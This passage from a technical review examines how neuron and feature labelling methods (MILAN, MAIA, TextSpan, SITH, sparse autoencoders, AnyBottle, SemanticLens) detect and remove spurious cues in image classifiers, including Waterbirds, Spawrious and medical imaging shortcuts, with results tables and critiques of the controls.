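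Deleting 13 neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 points, which closed 44% of the 11.1-point gap. The error rate on these pictures fell from 41.2% to 36.3%, so the edit removed only about 12% of the network's errors.

| Deletion | Accuracy with random names | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | – | – |
| 13 text neurons, stopping point read off the test pictures | 63.7% | 4.9 | 44% |
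| 8 text neurons, stopping point from held-back training pictures | 61.9% | 3.1 | 28% |
| Neurons ranked the same way, without labels | below 59.8% | under 1 | under 9% |

The last row is the most important control. The ranking in step 3 might have produced the gain by itself, since deleting a few unimportant neurons can sometimes improve a network. Hernandez and colleagues ranked all the neurons by the same measure, regardless of label, and deleted them in order. Accuracy improved by less than one point, so most of the gain came from restricting the deletions to neurons whose labels mention text.

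The row with eight neurons is a better guide to what an auditor would get. The figure of 13 neurons was chosen using test pictures with random names, and someone who had such pictures would already know about the problem. Without them, an auditor could watch accuracy on the held-back training pictures and stop removing neurons just before it starts to fall permanently. That rule stops at 8 neurons and gains 3.1 points. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because it is a net 31 more correct answers on 1,000 test pictures, from one network trained once.

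#### Why most of the gap remained

Even at the best stopping point, more than half of the gap and 287 of the 300 text neurons remained. The order of deletion may be part of the reason. Half of the held-out pictures had the correct name printed on them, so the text neurons the network relied on heavily were helpful there, as the grass neuron is on ordinary cow photographs, and were placed last in the deletion order. The procedure therefore starts with the text neurons the network relies on least and stops before reaching the ones it relies on most.

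Some of the 300 may also not be text neurons. MILAN is known to sometimes describe the rest of a picture instead of the highlighted region, and printed words would then appear in labels for neurons that respond to something else. Hernandez and colleagues did not report how many text labels MILAN gives to a network trained on the same ten classes without printed names, so the count has no baseline.

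The labels also lacked some useful details. MILAN labelled one neuron "words and letters", although it responded specifically to the printed words "airline" and "truck". An auditor could find this neuron with a keyword search, but could not learn from the label which classes it is likely to affect.

#### Knowing what to search for

As in the face audit, Hernandez and colleagues knew which words to search for, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels would have revealed an unsuspected cue. The labels might have done so here, because almost a third of the neurons in a classifier of ten kinds of object were labelled as being about text, and anyone counting the words in the labels would have noticed. A cue that occupied only five of the 1,024 neurons would be easy to miss with such a count.

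A smaller test in the same paper started from a label, with no cue suspected beforehand. Hernandez and colleagues searched an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18 for neurons whose labels combined very different things, and found one for animals and vehicles. It feeds directly into the output layer and strongly influences the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When they cut a military vehicle out of one photograph and pasted it into an unrelated one, the network classified the result as "amphibian". They interpreted this as a confusion between vehicles and animals.

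That interpretation is doubtful because the ImageNet class "amphibian" means an amphibious vehicle, so the network gave a nearly correct name for the object pasted into the picture. The neuron may well mix animals and vehicles, as its label indicates, but this picture does not show that the mixture caused an error.

### The tools MAIA uses

MILAN only describes 15 pictures, while MAIA can also run its own experiments. MAIA's language model is OpenAI's GPT-4V. Rott Shaham and colleagues give it a task, such as describing one neuron, and a written description of a library of Python functions. GPT-4V writes a program, receives the results, and then writes another program or gives its answer.

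One function runs the network under study on any list of pictures. It returns the neuron's activation on each picture, plus a copy of the picture with the most active region highlighted. The other functions are tools for finding or making pictures and for recording results:

- Fetching the neuron's exemplar set from a collection of pictures.
- Generating new pictures from a text prompt, using the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5.
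- Generating a picture and then editing it on instruction, using a model called InstructPix2Pix.
- Asking a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted regions, or to summarise what several pictures have in common.
- Logging the pictures and activations, so that later programs can use them.

The fresh copy of GPT-4V is given no information about the experiments so far. Rott Shaham and colleagues added it so that MAIA would not rely only on its own interpretation of pictures it had made to test a hypothesis. MAIA tended to use it when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the pictures were complicated.

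MAIA's image tools often limit what it can test. InstructPix2Pix handles unusual changes badly, such as replacing a person with a vase, and Stable Diffusion sometimes attaches a property to the wrong object. MAIA's instructions are to request replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") rather than deletions ("remove the bowtie"), which fail more often. In a separate test of neuron descriptions, the average result improved when Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger generator. They suggest that the quality of the tools may limit MAIA more than its skill in using them.

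### Dog breeds and backgrounds

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran the planted-cue test on Spawrious (Lynch et al., 2023), a dataset of synthetic pictures of four dog breeds against different backgrounds. In the training set, each breed mostly appears with one type of background, and in the test set the pairings change. The researchers chose Spawrious over Waterbirds and CelebA because those have only two classes.

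They trained a ResNet-18 on 22,810 of these pictures for one pass and kept another 2,534 with the same pairings for the later steps. The network scored 73.1% on the test set.

The last layer before the output has 512 neurons. Running the agent on each would have been expensive, so Rott Shaham and colleagues first narrowed them down with a sparse regression. It predicts the breed from a weighted sum of the activations, with a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes those of less useful neurons to exactly zero. A stronger penalty leaves fewer neurons, and they chose a strength that left 50.

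MAIA then examined each of the 50 neurons separately. It could see which of the 2,534 pictures activated the neuron most, and could generate more pictures. It often tested all four breeds in several settings, and if a neuron's top pictures all had the same background, it tested whether the background was responsible. It judged 22 neurons to be selective, meaning that they responded to one breed whatever the background, and the rest to be spurious. Rott Shaham and colleagues discarded the spurious neurons and fitted a new last layer to the other 22, using the same 2,534 pictures with the original pairings.

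The table gives accuracy on the test set with changed pairings. The balanced data are sets of 320 pictures in which breed and background are unrelated.

| Neurons kept | Number | Data used to fit the last layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (original network) | 512 | Original training set | 73.1% |
| Sparse regression's choice | 50 | Original pairings | 77.9% |
| Random choice from those 50 | 22 | Original pairings | 70.5% ± 5 |
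| Sparse regression's choice | 22 | Original pairings | 75.7% |
| MAIA's choice from the 50 | 22 | Original pairings | 83.7% |
| Sparse regression, penalty tuned for accuracy | 147 | Balanced | 83.0% |
| Sparse regression's choice | 22 | Balanced | 86.5% |

MAIA's selection raised accuracy by 10.6 points over the original network, cutting errors by 39%. Of that gain, 4.8 points came from the sparse regression that reduced the network to 50 neurons before MAIA examined any of them, and the other 5.8 came from MAIA's judgments of those neurons.

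#### Why sorting the neurons works

With the original pairings, a background neuron predicts the breed about as well as a breed neuron does, so sparse regression gives no basis for dropping it. Cutting the regression from 50 neurons to 22 lowered accuracy to 75.7%. With balanced data, the background neurons are no longer useful, and the regression reached 86.5% with 22 neurons. Separating the two kinds of neuron this way requires evidence from pictures with other pairings, and MAIA contributes by being able to generate that evidence.

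Refitting on biased pictures works because the new last layer can use only 22 neurons. If these respond to breed alone, the layer can't learn to use the background, even though background still predicts breed in the 2,534 pictures. If MAIA wrongly keeps a neuron that also responds to the background, the new layer can use that signal.

MAIA also had only 50 neurons to choose from. The first regression had discarded the other 462 using biased images, and some of those may have responded only to breed. The regressions on balanced data could choose from all 512, which may explain part of the remaining 2.8-point difference.

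#### How far to trust the comparisons

The random selections are the fairest control, because Rott Shaham and colleagues fitted the last layer without a penalty both for them and for MAIA's neurons. They drew 100 random sets of 22 neurons, and MAIA's result was 13.2 points above the average. If the ±5 is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about one random set in 200 or 300 would do as well, so MAIA's choice is unlikely to be luck. But they report only one selection by MAIA, so it is unclear how much the result would vary if MAIA examined the same 50 neurons again.

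The comparison with the regression's own 22 neurons is harder to interpret, because Rott Shaham and colleagues tested the penalised model directly, and a penalty shrinks all the weights, including the useful ones. The 8-point difference between 75.7% and 83.7% therefore reflects both a better choice of neurons and a different way of fitting the weights. Refitting the regression's 22 neurons without the penalty would have separated the two effects.

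"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" describes its result as close to what balanced data can achieve, even though MAIA had no access to such data. That is true of the dataset's own pictures, but an agent that generates every breed in several settings is producing a few balanced test pictures per neuron. The experiment left out a natural baseline, which is to generate 320 balanced pictures with Stable Diffusion and refit the last layer on them without any neuron labels. This would probably cost much less than 50 investigations by GPT-4V, but it only works for someone who already knows that the background should vary. The argument for using the agent is that it can work this out for itself.

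Collecting real balanced data may not take much work either. The regressions that matched or beat MAIA used 320 balanced pictures, and a person could note the background of that many in an hour or two. Finding pictures of the rare pairings is harder, because the original collection may not contain any. Later sections cover methods that retrain the last layer on balanced data.

The published figures cover only the test set with changed pairings. They don't include how well the refitted network does on pictures like those it was trained on, where removing the background neurons should make it perform worse.

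#### How much MAIA knew in advance

Rott Shaham and colleagues never told MAIA that backgrounds were the planted cue. Their prompt did describe the kind of pictures the network had been trained on, and it defined "spurious" and "selective" neurons. They say they did this so MAIA would avoid testing neurons on pictures far from the training data, such as other breeds or close-ups.

This still makes the task much easier than an ordinary audit. MAIA was told that some neurons were probably spurious and what a good neuron looked like, and pictures of dogs in scenery contain little to vary besides the dog and the scenery. In an audit of an ImageNet classifier, the cue could be a watermark, a bird feeder or a person's fingers, and many classes have no important cue. The experiment also did not include an uncontaminated network, so it gives no estimate of how often MAIA would call a harmless neuron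 spurious.

The image generator was another advantage. The Spawrious pictures came from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and MAIA generated its test pictures with v1.5. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that these are different models, but they are neighbouring versions with the same design and very similar training. MAIA's pictures probably looked a lot like the ones the classifier had learned from, so the neurons' activations on them were informative. If the classifier had been trained on real photographs, the generated pictures would have differed from the training data in lighting, texture and composition, and those differences could have changed the activations even if the change of background did not. Auditing a classifier of satellite images or medical scans would require a generator that can make convincing examples of them.

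### Comparing the two edits

The MAIA edit removed 39% of the errors and the MILAN edit 12%, but the edits and the cues differed, so these figures don't show that an agent is three times as good as a captioning method. Hernandez and colleagues set 13 neurons across the network to zero without changing any weights. Rott Shaham and colleagues discarded 490 of the 512 neurons in one layer and fitted new weights to the rest. Refitting alone can help, and it produced a 4.8-point gain before MAIA was used. In the MILAN experiment, the cue was a printed name that appeared on only half of the pictures, while in the MAIA experiment it was the background, which every dog picture had.

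A proper comparison would run MILAN and MAIA on the same network with the same edit. For example, someone could search MILAN's labels of the 50 Spawrious neurons for words like "beach", "snow" or "trees", drop the matching neurons, and refit the last layer exactly as for MAIA. MILAN would probably do worse because its captioning network sees only biased pictures, but neither paper reports this comparison. A person could also have sorted the 50 neurons. When Rott Shaham and colleagues tested neuron descriptions, eight researchers using MAIA's tools by hand needed a median of seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for difficult ones. At that rate, 50 neurons would take about 350 rounds, which is tedious but possible for a small team.

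### Newer models in the same framework

Rott Shaham and colleagues presented MAIA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, and other researchers have since replaced GPT-4V with newer models. Most of this work uses the agent to label neurons or investigate whole classifiers, so it is more useful for judging how practical the method is than for judging the Spawrious result.

Li and colleagues built their 2025 agent on MAIA's library and changed the way the agent runs experiments. MAIA had to fit each program inside a single function. The new agent can write several blocks of code and reuse variables from earlier experiments, so it can build on a result without recomputing it. It can also display text and pictures in any layout and use more recent models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

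*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compares several labelling methods on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. For MAIA, the researchers first tried three smaller open models, including an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, then replaced GPT-4V with GPT-4o, which they describe as cheaper and better. Even with GPT-4o, MAIA returned no description for about 10 neurons in the ResNet and 20 in the transformer, and they had to run those neurons again. In an edit like the Spawrious one, someone has to decide whether a neuron without a label stays in the network.

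*AnyBottle* (2026) adapts the agent to models that run on a researcher's own computers. These models can take in less text at once than the large commercial ones, so the prompt is a shortened version of MAIA's. The agent is prompted to run small experiments, with one to three new pictures or edits at a time, and to conclude after 25 rounds. When people used the tools by hand, seven rounds was enough for the median neuron, so a limit of 25 should cover most neurons, but it would have cut off work on the hardest ones.

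## Experiments on labelled directions and sparse features in vision transformers

Hernandez et al. and Rott Shaham et al. both edited small convolutional networks by removing individual neurons. Most later work uses vision transformers and labels attention heads, directions, or sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features.

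These experiments use directions and sparse features instead of single neurons for two reasons. First, a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, like the one MILAN found that fires on dog faces and cupcakes. Its label may name only one of them, but deleting the neuron removes its response to all of them. Second, a cue can be spread over many neurons. In the printed-names experiment, 300 neurons had labels about text, and deleting 13 of them closed less than half of the gap.

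*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares sparse autoencoder features with neurons. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers. They then rated 640 visualisations per layer, drawn at random from neurons and features, without knowing which was which. They and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer. The features also explained predictions better. When the researchers kept only the units that mattered most to a prediction, features recovered 94.1% of an ordinary vision transformer's class score and neurons recovered 61.4%, averaged over selections of different sizes.

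### Parts that add up

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers. It adds one more vector, the class token, which ends up summarizing the whole image. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between vectors, for example from a patch of sky to the class token, and an MLP block, which processes each vector separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vectors, and this running total is called the residual stream.

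Because the parts only add their outputs, the final summary is a sum with one term for each head and MLP. An auditor can drop a term to see what the summary would have been without that part's direct contribution. This doesn't remove the part's indirect effects, because later layers have already responded to what it added.

CLIP makes the terms easy to label because a text vector can directly describe a head's output. CLIP can also classify pictures without training on the classes. The user writes a phrase for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose phrase vector is most similar to the picture's vector.

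Most of the CLIP editing experiments below use Waterbirds. Accuracy on the mismatched groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, shows how much a classifier relies on the background. Accuracy on the matching groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, shows how much an edit hurts performance when the background is a helpful clue. These CLIP models were not trained on Waterbirds, so their reliance on backgrounds came from the captioned web images they were trained on.

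### Removing CLIP's location heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, first looked for the parts of CLIP that contribute most to its summary of an image. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs in a large model, ViT-L/14, with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Most of the attention layers also had little effect, which left 64 heads to label, 16 in each of the last four layers.

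Their labelling algorithm, TextSpan, starts from 3,498 short descriptions, such as "Photo with grainy, old film effect". ChatGPT wrote them, and the researchers prompted it for more of certain kinds, such as colours, after seeing the first results. For one head, let c_k be its output on picture k and r_j the vector of description j. TextSpan picks the description whose match with the output varies most from picture to picture, that is, the j with the largest

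Var_k ⟨c_k, r_j⟩.

A description that matches every picture equally well scores nothing, since it says nothing about how the head tells pictures apart. TextSpan then removes the chosen direction from every output,

c_k ← c_k − (⟨c_k, r_j⟩ / ‖r_j‖²) r_j,

and from every remaining description, so that the next pick adds something new. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could express, and averaged out the rest of the network, ImageNet accuracy was still 72.77%.

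Some heads had an obvious theme. Head 11 in layer 21 specialised in locations, and its top descriptions were of photographs from Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. Other heads specialised in shapes, textures, letters or the number of objects.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions and gave each head a role by hand. They then removed every head marked "geolocation" or "image-location" by replacing its contribution with an average. Some heads must have been hard to classify. The top five descriptions for head 4 in layer 22 were of dogs, toddlers, a waterfront, sports and a baby. Those for head 5 in layer 23 included tree branches, flowing water and a meadow, which describe natural scenery but no particular place.

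The table shows the results for three sizes of CLIP, as accuracy in per cent before and after the edit.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbirds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
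| Average over the test set | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |
| Worst group after removing ten random heads, best of five tries | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

The success case is ViT-L/14, whose worst-group accuracy rose by 25.2 points without any training. Accuracy on the matching groups fell by at most one point.

Removing ten random heads from ViT-L/14 raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points in the best of five tries, so choosing heads by their location labels added 15.2 points beyond that. This comparison is strict because picking the best of five tries requires group labels, which an auditor would usually lack. On ViT-B/16, the location labels added only 5.2 points beyond the best random try. The paper doesn't state how many location heads the edit removed, so ten random heads may not be the right comparison.

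The edit also left much of the model's reliance on the background in place. In ViT-L/14, landbird accuracy was 47.1 points lower on water than on land before the edit and 22.0 points lower after it. Background information could still reach the summary through heads with other labels or through indirect effects, which the edit doesn't alter.

Results for ViT-H/14 show that worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance on the background. Removing location heads reduced the effect of the background by about as much as in ViT-L/14, from 32.6 to 19.0 points for waterbirds and from 25.4 to 10.1 for landbirds. But worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%, because the model is biased towards answering "landbird" on any background, and removing location heads doesn't correct that.

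The cue was known from the start, as the experiment's heading, "Reducing known spurious cues", indicates. The labels alone would not have exposed the problem, because location heads are useful to a general-purpose model such as CLIP, which needs them to recognise a beach or a subway station. They become spurious only when the task is to sort birds, so the auditor has to judge a head together with a task, just as a neuron has to be judged together with a class. Gandelsman and colleagues did not report ImageNet accuracy after this edit, so its effect on accuracy for other kinds of picture is unknown.

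#### The same test on other networks

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) uses Waterbirds to test six networks, most of which have no text encoder. The researchers ablated components of each network and reported results for all four groups.

| Network | Worst group, before → after | Change on waterbirds on water | Change on landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
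| CLIP | 50.7% → 74.4% | −10.6 points | −9.1 points |
| DeiT | 73.3% → 81.5% | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| MaxViT | 77.7% → 81.4% | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| DINO | 80.0% → 91.1% | −4.1 | −2.6 |
| Swin | 83.4% → 87.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% → 97.8% | −0.5 | −0.3 |

CLIP gained the most accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds, but it also lost the most on pictures with the usual background. Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on how common mismatched pictures are. If 95% of the pictures a classifier sees have the usual background, the CLIP edit would lower average accuracy by roughly 8 points, because it loses 9 to 11 points on those pictures and gains 21 to 24 points on the other 5%. With the same mix, Gandelsman and colleagues' edit of ViT-L/14 would leave average accuracy roughly unchanged. DINOv2 had little to gain, since it already classified at least 96.7% of every group correctly.

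Text labels can also help reveal when a researcher has sorted heads badly. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) separates the parts of CLIP's heads that represent the type of bird from those that represent the background, then lists the text descriptions that fit each set best. In ViT-L/14, the descriptions include a prairie grouse and a penguin for the bird set, and "Urban park greenery" and "cozy home interior" for the background set. However, a plausible description is weaker evidence of correct sorting than a change in accuracy.

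### SITH: editing directions inside a head

A head may still be too large a part to remove. If head 4 in layer 22 responds to waterfronts, dogs and babies, an auditor who removes it loses all three responses. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) splits each head into 64 directions and labels those, using a method called Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads (SITH).

An attention head transforms each vector with a fixed matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra, rewrites that matrix as a sum of simple steps. Apart from the attention weight, which controls how much each patch contributes, the head turns an input vector x into

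Σ_i σ_i ⟨x, u_i⟩ v_i.

Here u_i is a direction in the input that the head responds to, v_i is the direction it then adds to the residual stream, and σ_i is the strength of the link between them. Setting one σ_i to zero removes that link and leaves the other 63 unchanged. The last four layers of ViT-L/14 contain 4 × 16 × 64 = 4,096 of these pairs of directions.

The decomposition uses only the network's weights, so no set of probing images can skew it. Gentile and colleagues describe the method as data-free, which is nearly right, but the labelling step subtracts an average image vector that they computed from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images.

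The labels come from ConceptNet, a multilingual database with about 1.35 million words and phrases. One phrase is often not enough, since a direction for "a red apple" would get the label "apple" or "red" if the list held only those two. SITH therefore describes each direction as a weighted mixture of five phrases. It picks them one at a time, and each time chooses the phrase γ with the highest value of

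⟨r, γ⟩ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the phrases already chosen),

where r is the part of the direction that the earlier phrases leave unexplained. The second term, with λ set to 0.3, favours phrases that belong together. Without it, the mixture fits the direction more closely but tends to be a jumble.

The labels are more specific than TextSpan's. TextSpan linked head 11 of layer 21 to Arizona, Cyprus and Seoul, while one direction in that head got the phrases "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california".

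The size of the phrase list also matters. Gentile and colleagues compared ConceptNet with three smaller lists, including the 3,498 descriptions used for TextSpan, and ConceptNet gave the closest fit with every labelling method they tried. Two of the smaller lists leave out unsafe content, so an auditor using them could not find a direction for violence. The labels fit less well in earlier layers, partly because the method interprets every direction as though it were in the final layer.

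#### Choosing directions with a language model

Gentile and colleagues considered 4,096 directions too many for a person to read, so they gave each direction's phrases to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model. They asked it to score from 1 to 5 how likely the phrases were to describe the scene or location of an outdoor picture. They then set σ_i to zero for every direction that scored 3 or more.

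Nobody had to read the labels one by one, but people still decided which kind of feature to treat as spurious. The prompt specified outdoor scenes, the kind of background used in Waterbirds. Its worked examples gave "living room", "kitchen sink" and "dining table" a score of 1, although a living room is as much a background as a forest is. The example for a score of 3 was "mountain peak", "hiker" and "hiking boots", so the cut-off also removes some directions that mix scenery with objects. This could harm a bird classifier, because a direction for gulls over a harbour might carry useful information about the bird.

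| Edit of ViT-L/14 | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions set to zero, average of five runs | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| TextSpan's location heads set to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| SITH's background directions set to zero | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing random directions made the model slightly worse, so the 22.7-point gain came from the choice of directions. This random baseline is an average, which makes it easier to beat than the best of five tries that Gandelsman and colleagues used.

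SITH's advantage over removing whole heads is small and depends on the comparison. SITH beat head removal by 2.6 points in the worst group when both edits set contributions to zero. But Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the heads' contributions with averages and, from almost the same starting point, reached 72.9% in the worst group and 84.2% overall, both better than SITH. Gentile and colleagues had a reason to rerun the head edit with zeros, since averages require a set of pictures, which a data-free method is meant to avoid, but that reason doesn't apply to an auditor who has pictures. A fairer test of the finer labels would replace SITH's directions with averages as well.

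The SITH results give overall and worst-group accuracy but not accuracy on the matching groups, so they don't show whether the finer edit reduced accuracy less on ordinary pictures, where it ought to help most.

Gentile and colleagues used the same procedure to make CLIP less responsive to unsafe pictures and captions, with a prompt that listed seven kinds of unsafe content. They tested whether an unsafe query would retrieve the matching safe item. The success rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for picture queries. Safe-CLIP, which other researchers had trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%, though it started from a different version of CLIP. Labels can evidently identify the right directions for one concept but help little with another, and it isn't possible to tell from the labels in advance which will happen.

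### Sparse features and the graffiti on freight cars

The directions that SITH labels are fixed by the matrix of each head. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activations instead. In the version used for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, it converts an activation vector x into a list of feature activations

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),

where TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and then rebuilds the vector as W_dec z + b. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to make the rebuilt vector as close to x as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to settle on one recognisable thing.

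People annotated 200 of these features per layer in three networks, about 6,600 in all, and checked one another's interpretations. The researchers see automatic labelling as a future goal and consider it much harder for images than for text.

To find the features behind a prediction, they estimate how strongly a feature u in one layer affects the class score m by way of a feature d in the next layer:

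I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′),

where u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. This approximates how much the class score would change, through d alone, if u returned to its typical level. Starting from the last layer, the procedure keeps the three most important features, then the three in the layer before that matter most to those, and so on back to the first layer. The result is a small diagram called a circuit. For one photograph of a freight car, the circuit shows that the "freight car" feature depends on features for graffiti, containers and wheels.

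The researchers then tried to stop the model from relying on spurious cues for seven ImageNet classes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* had already reported a cue for each class, such as graffiti for freight cars. For each class, the researchers took one image containing the cue, examined its circuit, identified the spurious feature by hand and ablated it.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC on cue-only pictures, seven classes |
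|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature ablated per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

Neuhaus and colleagues used the AUC as their measure for Spurious ImageNet. Ablating one feature per class achieved 79% of the gain from SpuFix, their edit. SpuFix analyses all the training pictures of a class, whereas the ablation started from one picture, so the result is good evidence that a feature found in one picture works for other pictures in its class.

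The result on these seven classes is weaker evidence of how much such repairs achieve in general. SpuFix raised a vision transformer's mean AUC by 0.063 on these classes, but by only 0.009 on the full set of 100 classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. The two transformers may differ, but in the seven classes a single, clear cue probably caused most of the errors.

The loss of 0.1 points on ImageNet may be negligible, but it amounts to about 50 of the 50,000 validation pictures, as many as one class has. A graffiti feature could matter to some other class, and damage to that class would barely change the overall average. SpuFix avoids this risk by changing the score of only one class. The experiment has no worst-group accuracy because ImageNet has no group labels, and the AUC doesn't measure how often the network would misclassify mismatched pictures.

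Sparse features also leave out some information. The researchers accepted an autoencoder if it left less than 15% of the variance unexplained, and they treated the remainder as a separate "error" item in their circuits. If part of a cue is in the remainder, ablating the cue's feature won't remove that part.

### AnyBottle: naming everything a classifier uses

In the three CLIP edits with known selection rules, or in the freight-car repair, someone knew what to look for before reading any label.

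*AnyBottle* comes closer to an audit that doesn't start from a suspected spurious feature. It builds a new classifier from a short list of sparse features, and an agent modelled on MAIA then names every feature on the list.

The method starts with a frozen image network, a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations, and an ordinary "teacher" classifier trained on the same network. The new classifier begins with almost no features and gains one per round. In each round, the algorithm finds the images on which the new classifier differs most from the teacher, then looks for regions that affect the teacher's prediction but not yet the new classifier's. Among the features active in those regions, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which helped classify chainsaws, and round 15 added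 one for small spheres, which helped classify golf balls.

Across six image datasets, the finished classifiers used 145 features on average, and their accuracy was 0.4 points below the teacher's. Adding features at random required 231 features and left accuracy 2.1 points below the teacher's.

This design suits an audit because the list is short enough for an agent to investigate every feature by generating and editing pictures, which would be impractical for the thousands of features in a full autoencoder. The final step is also a weighted sum of the named features, so each weight shows directly how much its feature counts towards a class.

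None of the main experiments removes an unwanted feature, however. They measure accuracy, the number of features and how consistent each feature's top pictures are, but not how a repair changes average or worst-group accuracy. The researchers point out that a teacher that relies on a shortcut will produce a classifier that relies on it too. They expect people to spot such shortcuts more easily in a short list of names, but they did not test this and left checking the agent's names to future work.

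Waterbirds would make a simple test. Someone could train the teacher on its biased images, show the named features to a reviewer who doesn't know the dataset, and delete the ones the reviewer rejects. The reviewer's choices would show whether the names reveal which features represent the background, and accuracy on each of the four groups would show the effect of deleting the rejected features.

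## Case reports from medical imaging

A dermatologist may lay a ruler beside a suspicious mole or mark the skin around it in ink before photographing it, and a patient with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) may already have a chest drain when the X-ray is taken. A classifier trained on such images can learn to detect these signs of suspicion or treatment instead of the disease.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) recounts a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a network trained on a large public set of chest X-rays detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without them. The second figure matters more to a hospital, because patients without a drain may still need the diagnosis. On skin images, Bissoto and colleagues removed the lesion itself and found that classifiers stayed accurate.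 *CAMEO* (2026) takes this as evidence that the classifiers used rulers, ink markings, hair and the borders of the frame. X-rays also carry printed text and markers, which predict disease if they differ between hospitals and one hospital treats sicker patients.

Medical images are hard for labelling methods too, because general models cover little of the medical vocabulary. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) switched to a stronger language model for skin images because the ones they had used on photographs tended to give "generic, non-medical labels". A specialised model doesn't always help. *MedSAE* (2025) used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, to name sparse autoencoder features of a chest X-ray model. The best name reached a detection accuracy of 0.82, but other high-ranking names included "Normal adult chest radiograph" and a longer phrase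 with the same meaning, neither of which gives an auditor anything to check.

The evidence from medicine consists of case reports, each covering a few networks at most. They can show that a method finds real problems in real networks, but like the ImageNet surveys, they can't show how often it misses them.

### How SemanticLens searches neurons by text

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed case in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Their method maps each neuron into the embedding space of an image-text model such as CLIP, so an auditor can search for neurons with words.

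SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate neuron k most strongly and crops each one to the part that caused the activation. The image-text model F turns each crop x into a vector, and the average over the exemplar set E_k is the neuron's position:

ϑ_k = (1/|E_k|) Σ F(x), summed over x in E_k.

The same model turns a phrase t into a vector. The match between phrase and neuron is

s(t, ϑ_k) − s(∅, ϑ_k),

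where s is cosine similarity and ∅ is an empty text. A neuron scores above zero only if the phrase fits it better than no phrase at all. Once the neurons have positions, searching for a new concept takes one more text vector and no further runs of the classifier.

To audit a classifier, people list valid and spurious concepts for a class, then record each neuron's best score on each list. Concept Relevance Propagation traces predictions backwards through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed. An important neuron that matches the spurious list suggests that the classifier may rely on a spurious feature. If a neuron matches neither list, a person needs to look at its example images.

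Dreyer and colleagues' best example of an unsuspected cue came from that last category. In an ImageNet network, several neurons that mattered for the class "ox" matched none of the phrases on their first list. The missing matches led them to look at the pictures for these neurons, and they found neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which accompany oxen in the training photographs. They then generated pictures with some of these cues and no ox. One cue alone rarely confused the network, with AUCs above 0.98. With an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

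### The audit of a melanoma classifier

The medical audit used a VGG-16 network that Dreyer and colleagues trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 magnified skin photographs. The network classifies each photograph as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or "other". The audit also used WhyLesionCLIP, an image-text model already trained on skin lesions.

Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. Dreyer and colleagues turned each letter into phrases, such as "ragged border" for B and "blue-white veil" for C, and added phrases for harmless moles and other skin diseases. They also listed 23 phrases for spurious features such as rulers, plasters, ink, hair, reddened skin and dark picture corners.

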